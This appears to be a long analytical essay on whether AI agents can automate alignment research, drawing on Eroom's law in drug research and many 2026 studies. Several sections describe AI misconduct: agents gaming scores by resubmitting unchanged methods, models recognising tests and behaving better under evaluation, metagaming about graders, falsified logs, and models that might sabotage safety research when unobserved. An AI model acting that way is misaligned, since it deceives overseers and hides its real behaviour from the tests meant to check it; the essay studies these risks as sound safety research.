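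The researchers decided nearly everything except the method. For each fault, they specified the behaviour to correct, the model to train, and three to five *benchmarks* (standard tests with automatic scoring). Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data, and another copy of Claude read their code to enforce these rules. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

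For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They then combined the shares from each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the nth root for n benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by exploiting one easy benchmark.

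Anthropic reports that the agents improved the models on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. Chen and colleagues then checked the methods in three ways. They tested the agents' top-scoring method for each fault on a benchmark withheld from the agents, and it beat the untrained model every time. They also applied methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. Finally, they used Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to draw out bad behaviour, and found improvements for almost every fault and conversation length.

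Petri is the cleanest of these checks because the researchers did not use its results to make any choices. They used the hidden benchmark, by contrast, to choose which leading method to take into the other two tests.

In a separate experiment, agents given only one benchmark found methods that did not generalise. A drug company that tunes its compounds on a single assay runs the same risk. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing, before the agents started, several benchmarks that measured the same fault in different ways.

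### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Even if all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through measurement error, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

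Anthropic repeats that caution on its website, but a chart there for deception shows agents closing 85% of the gap and people 20%, which is the average for six researchers' proposals. According to the same page, the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human proposal closed roughly 60 to 70% of the gap.

In a further test, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This test is more relevant to real AI development than repairing small models. But the agents had optimised the same Petri score that the researchers reported, so the 65% does not measure performance on an unseen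 test. Anthropic's full training also has to address many problems besides these ten.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts across the study, or 2.4%. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. The monitor also ran on Opus 4.8, so it may have missed cheating that this model has trouble recognising.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a less defined task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They used the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that works on tables receives data unlike what it has seen before.

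The agents again ran on Opus 4.8. They had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus processors for experiments, and each had to produce a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on the conference's six-point scale. The personas paper got 2 (reject) and the other got 1 (strong reject).

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

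The reviewers rejected the papers mainly because of what the agents had chosen to test and the conclusions they drew. In the personas paper, the agent had picked its five main traits by hand, trained on little data without justifying the amount, and used a measure that may have been circular. In the detection paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He also found that the paper added little to earlier work. Both papers were also hard to read.

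The agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own first ideas, but the agents gave them up after small, weak experiments. If an experiment has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops an idea after one failure will discard about 70% of its good ideas. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and never returned to any of them. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

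Each agent could ask an AI reviewer to assess its draft, and the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI reviewer saw only bad papers, so its rejections don't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

They repeated the detection task with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a more realistic data set but made no original contribution. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and leaving little for a convincing experiment.

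The study used a small sample of two questions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already spent months answering the same questions in their own way. No human researchers attempted the questions in the six days the agents had. The agents had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They disclose this and have released the reviews so that others can check their interpretation.

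### Why the same model did well and badly

Opus 4.8 powered the agents in both Chen's study and Kirgis's main runs, so a difference in the model can't explain the opposite results. Chen's agents got a numerical result after every attempt and could try again, whereas Kirgis's agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when an approach had failed, and they decided badly. This contrast looks like the one between execution and judgment in drug research.

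The standards also differed. Chen's agents had to improve a model, while Kirgis's had to write something new enough for a leading conference. Of the methods Chen's agents proposed for reducing sycophancy, 98% used the same published technique, so a conference reviewer might well have rejected many of them as unoriginal. Originality would matter little to a company that only wanted a less sycophantic model.

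Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to game the assessment, whereas both studies that gave agents a score did. A fixed score helps an agent find good methods, but the agent can also exploit it.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, offers evidence that AI models' judgment is improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

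Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the figures do not mean that Claude has better judgment than they do. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those. A model that beat researchers in 64% of the bad moments and 20% of the good ones would win more than half the time overall only if researchers went wrong in over two-thirds of all their decisions.

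Another weakness is that the judge had the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to estimate the outcome of the model's suggestion, which nobody carried out. This makes it easy to reject a human choice that turned out badly and to favour one that turned out well. The judge might also favour suggestions from models similar to itself.

The test is therefore more useful for comparing Claude models than for comparing Claude with people. It also covers only decisions within an investigation that someone had already decided to start. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals. The company sells Claude and has an interest in reporting progress, but it published the less flattering 20% figure in a footnote.

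### How varied the ideas are

An agent that can test hundreds of ideas gains less if the ideas are all alike. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared hypotheses from 26 language models with those of working scientists. They extracted the central puzzle from recent papers, mostly in biology and medicine, and asked the models to propose answers without seeing the papers' own hypotheses. They then asked the scientists who wrote the papers to rate the models' ideas, and 6,749 of them returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

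Models that answer without reasoning first produced a narrower range of hypotheses than reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But every model was less likely than the scientists to propose a *null hypothesis*, a hypothesis that there is no effect or difference. In drug research, this might be that a popular target has nothing to do with the disease.

Kirgis's results are consistent with this. Both of his agents wrote papers about negative findings, but they had started with positive hypotheses and changed course when their experiments failed. That is a different skill from proposing in advance that an effect does not exist and designing an experiment strong enough to show it.

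The two Anthropic studies differ on how much variety helps. Different starting directions greatly improved the results on weak-to-strong supervision. For the ten faults, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that did not, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents different human ideas did not help either.

One possible reason is that all of Chen's agents began with a survey of published methods, which already reflected much human judgment. In a single test on sycophancy, removing the survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Known techniques may also be good enough for well-studied faults, which would leave less to gain from unusual ideas.

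Bao and colleagues also tested whether software could pick out the better hypotheses. They asked three AI models to rate the ideas as the scientists had, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any question. A model they trained on the scientists' ratings did better. For biology, it correctly predicted which of two ideas a scientist would find more novel 69% of the time. Human conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better only 61% of the time, though that is a different task.

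The scientists' ratings are an imperfect standard because the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and nobody tested whether the ideas they liked were true. The same preference could have affected the reviewers in Kirgis's study, although it can't easily explain faults such as hand-picked data. Bao's models also started from puzzles that people had chosen, so the study provides little evidence about whether AI can find a good problem.

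Hao and co-workers found a similar pattern in an analysis of 41.3 million papers, cited in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% fall in the range of topics studied. Some of the threefold difference may arise because productive scientists are quicker to try AI.

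### More code, but fewer extra releases

Software companies use AI tools widely enough that their effects can be measured outside experiments. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares the number of *commits* (saved sets of changes) made by developers who adopted AI tools with the number made by similar developers who did not. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

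The gains were smaller at each stage closer to users. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, the extra coding led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total downloads did not rise to match. App makers face something like the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a new app must compete with existing ones for users' time.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two count equally, the usual formula in economics is:

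output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose AI effort and human effort both start at 1. Raising AI effort by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by only 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the result resembles the earlier calculation, in which making drug discovery free barely reduced the cost of a new drug. Human effort here includes testing, coordination and paperwork as well as judgment, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the bottleneck comes from poor choices.

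Checking the code is one of these bottlenecks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and co-authors, follows a company that introduced a "2x mandate" for its developers. AI came to write about 90% of the company's *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the changes were as follows:

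| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | about 211 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 99 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that went through without human review rose about ninefold. The share of pull requests that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

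The company's acceptance rate, adjusted for author, month and size of the change, was the same for AI-written pull requests as for others. This is some evidence that their quality was no worse. But the company was changing its checks at the same time, and a steady acceptance rate can't show whether the new checks caught as many mistakes as the old ones. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer between the first human review and acceptance.

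*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI research code from 224 organisations. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of other pull requests, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may have caused it. The review rate fell below 30% among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably those who run many agents at once. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written code, so these contributors were already unusual.

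Anthropic reports similar pressure. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Human review has become a bottleneck, and employees have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. Anthropic now uses Claude to check every proposed change. When it ran this check on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That figure doesn't count false alarms, which people would also have to review.

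## Does the precedent apply to alignment research?

AI agents can already carry out some alignment research for far less than people cost. Chen and colleagues spent roughly $4 an hour running the model behind each agent, not counting the processors for its experiments, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. The cost of many experiments in drug research collapsed too, yet each new drug became more expensive. The argument that alignment research could go the same way has five premises:

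1. Many steps of drug research became far cheaper to carry out.
2. The number of new drugs per research dollar did not rise with this change.
3. Poorly chosen targets and tests were a major reason.
4. Alignment research also filters many ideas through stand-in measures whose link to real safety is weak or unknown.
5. AI is making alignment experiments cheaper faster than it is improving the choice of problems and tests.

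The first premise is well established for making compounds, screening them and reading DNA. The second is well established up to 2010, and the ratio seems to have been roughly flat since. The third is plausible but unproven. Choices of targets and tests clearly mattered at companies such as AstraZeneca, but nobody has measured how much of the 80-fold decline they caused.

If all five premises hold, the number of alignment experiments will probably grow much faster than useful knowledge about alignment, unless something else improves the choice of problems and tests. The extra experiments could still be useful, and alignment research need not suffer its own 80-fold decline, because some causes of Eroom's law have no obvious counterpart in alignment. For example, a new drug has to compete with cheap copies of old ones, whereas developers can often add a new alignment method to those they already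 use.

### Targets, assays and mice

The fourth premise depends on how well the parts of the two fields match. The closest thing to a drug target in alignment is a research question or a *threat model*, an account of how an AI system could cause harm.

| Drug research | Closest match in alignment research | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Threat model or research question | Biologists can look for a target's effects in patients, but a threat model may concern AI systems that nobody has built |
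| Assay | Alignment evaluation | A model may recognise the test and change its behaviour |
| Animal model | Small or deliberately misaligned AI model | Researchers can copy an AI model exactly, rewind it and inspect its internal workings |
| Approval after trials in patients | Safe behaviour in real use | Alignment has no independent final trial before people rely on the system |

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain why alignment researchers need stand-ins for direct tests. Developers can't safely put an advanced AI system in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead test its honesty, look for warning signs in its internal workings or study weaker models, and then have to judge how far the results apply. Improving a model's abilities is easier, because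 researchers can usually measure the ability they care about.

Choosing a problem and choosing a test are also harder to separate in alignment research than in drug research. A drug company can switch assays and keep its target, but a different alignment test may amount to a different definition of the problem. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, the alignment researcher David Africa (2026) uses *formalisation* to mean turning a vague worry into a precise question that someone can study. One of his examples is defining "deceptive alignment" (roughly, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims) precisely enough that researchers can be confident a test measures it.

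Alignment research has an advantage over drug research that relies on animals. A mouse differs from a person in ways that no researcher can change, while a small AI model can come from the same family as a large one. For instance, the methods that Chen's agents found still worked on larger models. Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave and call them *model organisms*, a term borrowed from biology. As with healthy animals in which scientists have induced a disease, a fault that researchers create may work differently from one that develops by itself.

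Results can also fail to transfer between models of similar ability. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined 180 transcripts from three leading models. They tried several *scaffolds*, the instructions and tools that surround a model in use. The same scaffold raised one model's score for supporting verification to the maximum but left another's unchanged.

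### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a compound, which binds a protein the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, an AI model can pick up signs that it is in a test and behave differently. As models get better at recognizing tests, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*, a test can lose predictive validity even though nobody has changed it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, researchers will see misbehaviour in 8.2% of tests. If a later version recognises 80% of them, the figure falls to 2.8%, although the model's behaviour in real use hasn't improved.

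In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on a stage of the training behind OpenAI's o3 model that came before any safety training. This stage was meant to improve the model's abilities and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The model was never trained on alignment tests during this stage, but the share of these tests in which it wrote that it might be being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

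Bronson Schoen of Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI returned to this training run in a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog. On tests of ability, the model never mentioned being in an alignment test, so it wasn't making that remark in every test. But on both ability and alignment tests, it increasingly reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor its work, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call *metagaming*. More recent training runs showed the same increase.

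A model's reasoning about whether it is being tested affects its behaviour. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on the validity of AI tests, the Apollo and OpenAI researchers saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they inserted the idea that it was in a test. But growing awareness doesn't always make a model look better. During the o3 run, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose in many of the tests. A model may also behave worse in a test because it recognises that its actions have no real consequences.

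Researchers can't rely on what a model writes to measure the problem. In one test, which gave o3 a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about being graded. OpenAI was still looking for a way to tell which. The same doubt applies to newer figures from Apollo, reported by the trade outlet Forkast, which show written awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5.

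*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six openly available models write with their internal activity. In each model, a pattern of internal activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of every model's answers to a set of honesty-test prompts contained no sign that it suspected a test. Models were hardly more likely to mention testing when the prompt looked most test-like internally. Some of the internal pattern may only reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and everyday chat. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was in a test.

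Another approach is to ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The scores measure how well a model can identify tests when asked, which may be better than it does unprompted. They also depend on the sample, because every model rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues had to correct for this.

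Better simulations make simulated work harder to tell from real work on ordinary tasks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulated AI research assistant that copies the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They gave models pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one from real work at AISI. On everyday tasks, the best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance.

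The models could still recognise the most important tests, which gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues think such recognition "may be unavoidable", because companies probably don't yet give models tasks like these, so the tasks seem suspicious. If companies start to do so, models might be just as suspicious of the real tasks, and the tests would become representative again. None of the four models in the study sabotaged the research, but a model that would sabotage it only when confident of not being caught could also have passed.

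*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a formal version of this argument. A model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test produce the same test results, so no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish them. This is true whether the second model is scheming or has adapted to quirks of the tests. The argument covers only behaviour under test, so evidence from real use or from inside the model could still distinguish the two.

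Automated research could make the problem worse. An agent that tries hundreds of training methods and keeps the one with the highest score may choose a method that teaches the model to recognise tests, because such a method can score as well as one that makes the model safer. This is a conjecture, and the small models that Chen's agents trained are probably worse at recognising tests than the leading models.

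### Tests checked against real use

For common faults, researchers can measure how well a test predicts behaviour by comparing its results with what the model does once people use it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then compared the rates with those after release.

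Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were right in seven, about as many as guessing would get. It is a little unfair to judge these tests as forecasts, because the prompts are meant to find failures, but readers of a company's safety report may well treat them as forecasts.

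For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predicted rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. Its largest error was underestimating the rate of needlessly using web search as a calculator by a factor of 21.

Outsiders can use a similar method without access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) based its predictions on conversations that users had agreed to publish in 2023 and 2024. The predictions were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for the faults most connected with agents, such as lying about tool use. The old conversations contain little work by agents, so the predictions were least accurate for the kind of AI system companies are now building.

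Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 11 models by how often they misbehaved in these ordinary conversations. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, which is meant to draw out dangerous behaviour, so everyday faults may be a good guide to dangerous ones. More worryingly, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults. In that case, the Petri improvements that Chen and colleagues found would be weaker evidence about serious misbehaviour.

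The fourth premise is therefore too sweeping for common faults in ordinary conversation, where researchers have measured how well tests predict real use and begun to improve them. The premise is much stronger for rare and serious misbehaviour. A sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including a fault only if that fault occurs at least three times per 100,000 conversations. A model that misbehaves only when it has an unusual opportunity could do so far less often.

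### Speeding up the whole loop

The best reason to doubt that the precedent applies is probably that alignment experiments run entirely on computers, so AI could make nearly every step cheaper. In drug development, clinical trials stayed slow and expensive, which is partly why faster screening did little to reduce the cost of a drug. If drug discovery and trials had both become ten times cheaper, the cost of each new drug would have fallen tenfold even with the same success rate.

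It matters most for faults that researchers can measure well, such as the ten that Chen and colleagues chose. If the final score measures the fault poorly, however, the whole loop resembles the design-make-test loop that drug chemists ran using binding scores.

A forecast titled *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research on how easily AI could speed them up. Safety research scores better on how little a shortage of computing power limits it, averaging 8.1 out of 10 against 4.5 for capabilities research, but much worse on the quality of feedback, with 3.4 against 7.5. These are rough opinions, since the author spent about a week on the forecast and combined personal ratings with those of three AI models.

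One reader of the forecast disagreed that capabilities research would move faster than alignment research. As AI systems take on tasks that last weeks or months, capabilities researchers will have to wait longer for test results or rely on quicker stand-ins. Many alignment experiments could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. If so, slow tests or reliance on stand-ins would hamper capabilities research, much as they have hampered drug development.

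### Can AI supply the judgment?

Cheap experiments might improve researchers' judgment. Researchers learn which experiments are worth doing largely by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and this knowledge goes out of date as a field changes. A team that sees ten times as many results might therefore learn to choose better experiments.

What researchers learn from experiments depends on what the results measure. Drug chemists saw many binding scores and learned to make compounds that bind tightly. Genomics improved the choice of drug targets only once researchers used it to study disease in people. Frequent alignment experiments should likewise improve judgment about faults that show up in real use, but they could also teach researchers to trust a misleading test. Researchers who read only an AI agent's summary of an experiment may also learn less than if they had run it themselves.

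AI models could also acquire good judgment, which would make the fifth premise false. Anthropic's comparison of Claude's suggestions with its researchers' mistaken detours is some evidence of progress toward this. Given the contrast between Chen's results and Kirgis's, the premise looks right for now, but that could change quickly.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the usual training methods will be enough. They distinguish *crisp* tasks, where experts can agree whether an answer is right, from *fuzzy* ones, where they may not. Human judgment is reliable for some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a picture, but systematically flawed for others, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI system. An AI trained on people's approval of its answers to questions of the second kind will learn to avoid only the mistakes that people notice.

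Training on easier tasks might still produce good judgment on harder ones, much as students learn from problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this could work, but point out that nobody can confirm it directly without a way to evaluate the harder task.

### Can AI build better tests?

The drug industry's worst tests stayed in use partly because better ones needed patients, human tissue or years of biological research. Tests of AI models are mostly software, which agents can write. OpenAI's simulation and AISI's research assistant show that people can improve these tests considerably within a year or so, and agents might do so faster. Since a small gain in accuracy can matter more than a large gain in throughput, improving tests could be among the most valuable uses of agents.

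Someone still has to check a new test against the outcome it is supposed to predict. Developers can do that for faults that appear often in real use, as OpenAI did, but not for behaviour that has never occurred. Agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model taking the test what it is for. If other agents then use a flawed test to score their work, the flaw will affect all of it.

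### Would one good method be enough?

Eroom's law is about output per dollar, which may be the wrong measure for alignment research. A drug helps people with one disease, whereas a developer could apply a successful alignment method to every model it makes. If a single method solved most of the problem, it would hardly matter that researchers had wasted money on thousands of others. Even in the drug industry, companies kept producing new drugs throughout the decline in efficiency by spending more.

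The hard part is knowing which method works. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and a test passes 80% of the good ideas and 2% of the bad ones. If 1,000 ideas are tested, about one good idea and 20 bad ones pass on average. If 100,000 are tested, 80 good ideas and about 2,000 bad ones pass. The larger search almost certainly finds a method that works, but in both searches an idea picked at random from those that pass has about a 4% chance of being good. A stricter threshold would improve those odds, though only a little if the test is inaccurate.

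Developers can also combine several methods more freely than chemists can usually combine drugs. A dozen partly effective methods might then protect against most faults, provided they don't all fail in the same situation.

### No Phase III

A drug company with poor laboratory tests usually finds out in clinical trials. These failures are expensive, but most of the failed drugs never reach patients outside the trials. Alignment has no equivalent independent trial, so developers might discover a false positive only after the system has done harm. The precedent therefore understates the damage that bad choices in alignment research could do.

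Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which AI agents help establish that the next generation is safe, and those agents then do the same for their successors. Each judgment of safety depends on the previous one. If the researchers have a 95% chance of being right about each generation, they have only about a 60% chance of being right about ten in a row.

Another concern is how researchers combine evidence. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and this dependence between studies is harder to find when there are more of them. The same problem limits how much a drug company can gain from adding similar laboratory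 tests.

The contrast with drugs is weaker for mild faults. OpenAI measured the calculator fault after release, and companies can correct such faults in the next model, much as doctors report side effects that the trials missed. Companies can also release a system to a few users first. This feedback works as long as early failures are small and visible, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about a system so capable that its first serious failure could be catastrophic.

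### Tests, people or volume

People who study automated alignment research disagree about what holds it back. Africa believes the main bottlenecks are formalisation and strategic judgment. In March 2026 he expected AI to take over almost all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He expected AI to improve formalisation modestly, perhaps twofold within 18 months, by helping people brainstorm. Of the five research agendas he considered, three explicitly lacked the right precise questions.

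Africa would stop funding people mainly to implement experiments and spend the money on senior researchers who are good at choosing problems, and on the tools they need. This is the closest match to the lesson about target choice. He admits that the quantitative evidence on AI's ability to formalise problems is thin, and he has low confidence in his hiring advice. He also describes strategic judgment as his own team's main job, so he may be inclined to think it hard to replace.

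*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that institutions are holding back alignment research. In its view, research organisations have to build the capacity to use automated research, and smarter models will not do that for them. The paper rejects the claim that alignment research is limited mainly by the ability of AI models and will therefore speed up as they improve. Some forecasters who accept that claim expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. AstraZeneca's experience of rewarding its teams for volume lends some support to the paper's view.

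The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, concentrates on whether people can tell good research from bad. He divides research into three kinds:

- "number-go-up" work, in which a clear score improves or doesn't
- "normal science", in which experiments or mathematics can settle most questions
- conceptual work, in which people mainly have to think about whether an argument is right

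Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is the kind of work whose results people have a good record of evaluating. He would automate that work first and use it to improve the evaluation of everything else, for example by studying how AI behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. He thinks this has "a real shot" at success, but only if developers provide enough time and resources. The equivalent in drug research would be using the extra screening capacity to develop better assays.

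Bowkis and colleagues want much of the same research but are less confident that it will work in time. They think even experimental work involves many small judgments, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a transcript, so less of the research may be easy to check than Carlsmith supposes. The forecast that compared safety with capabilities research also recommends investing in tests, including benchmarks and deliberately misaligned models. It also says people should write detailed research proposals so that agents have well-chosen problems to work on.

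Chen and colleagues give the most direct support for volume. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods on a scale that people can't match, and people then refine the best methods. They expect this to be practical soon for well-understood faults, and they deliberately chose faults that existing benchmarks could measure. Africa could accept most of their results and still think the important problems are different ones.

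Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers would take a project that finished after the agent's training data ends, give the agent the notes, code and meeting records up to some point in the middle, and compare its next decisions with those of the original team. Because the project's outcome is already known, the comparison would depend less on whether reviewers like the agent's ideas.
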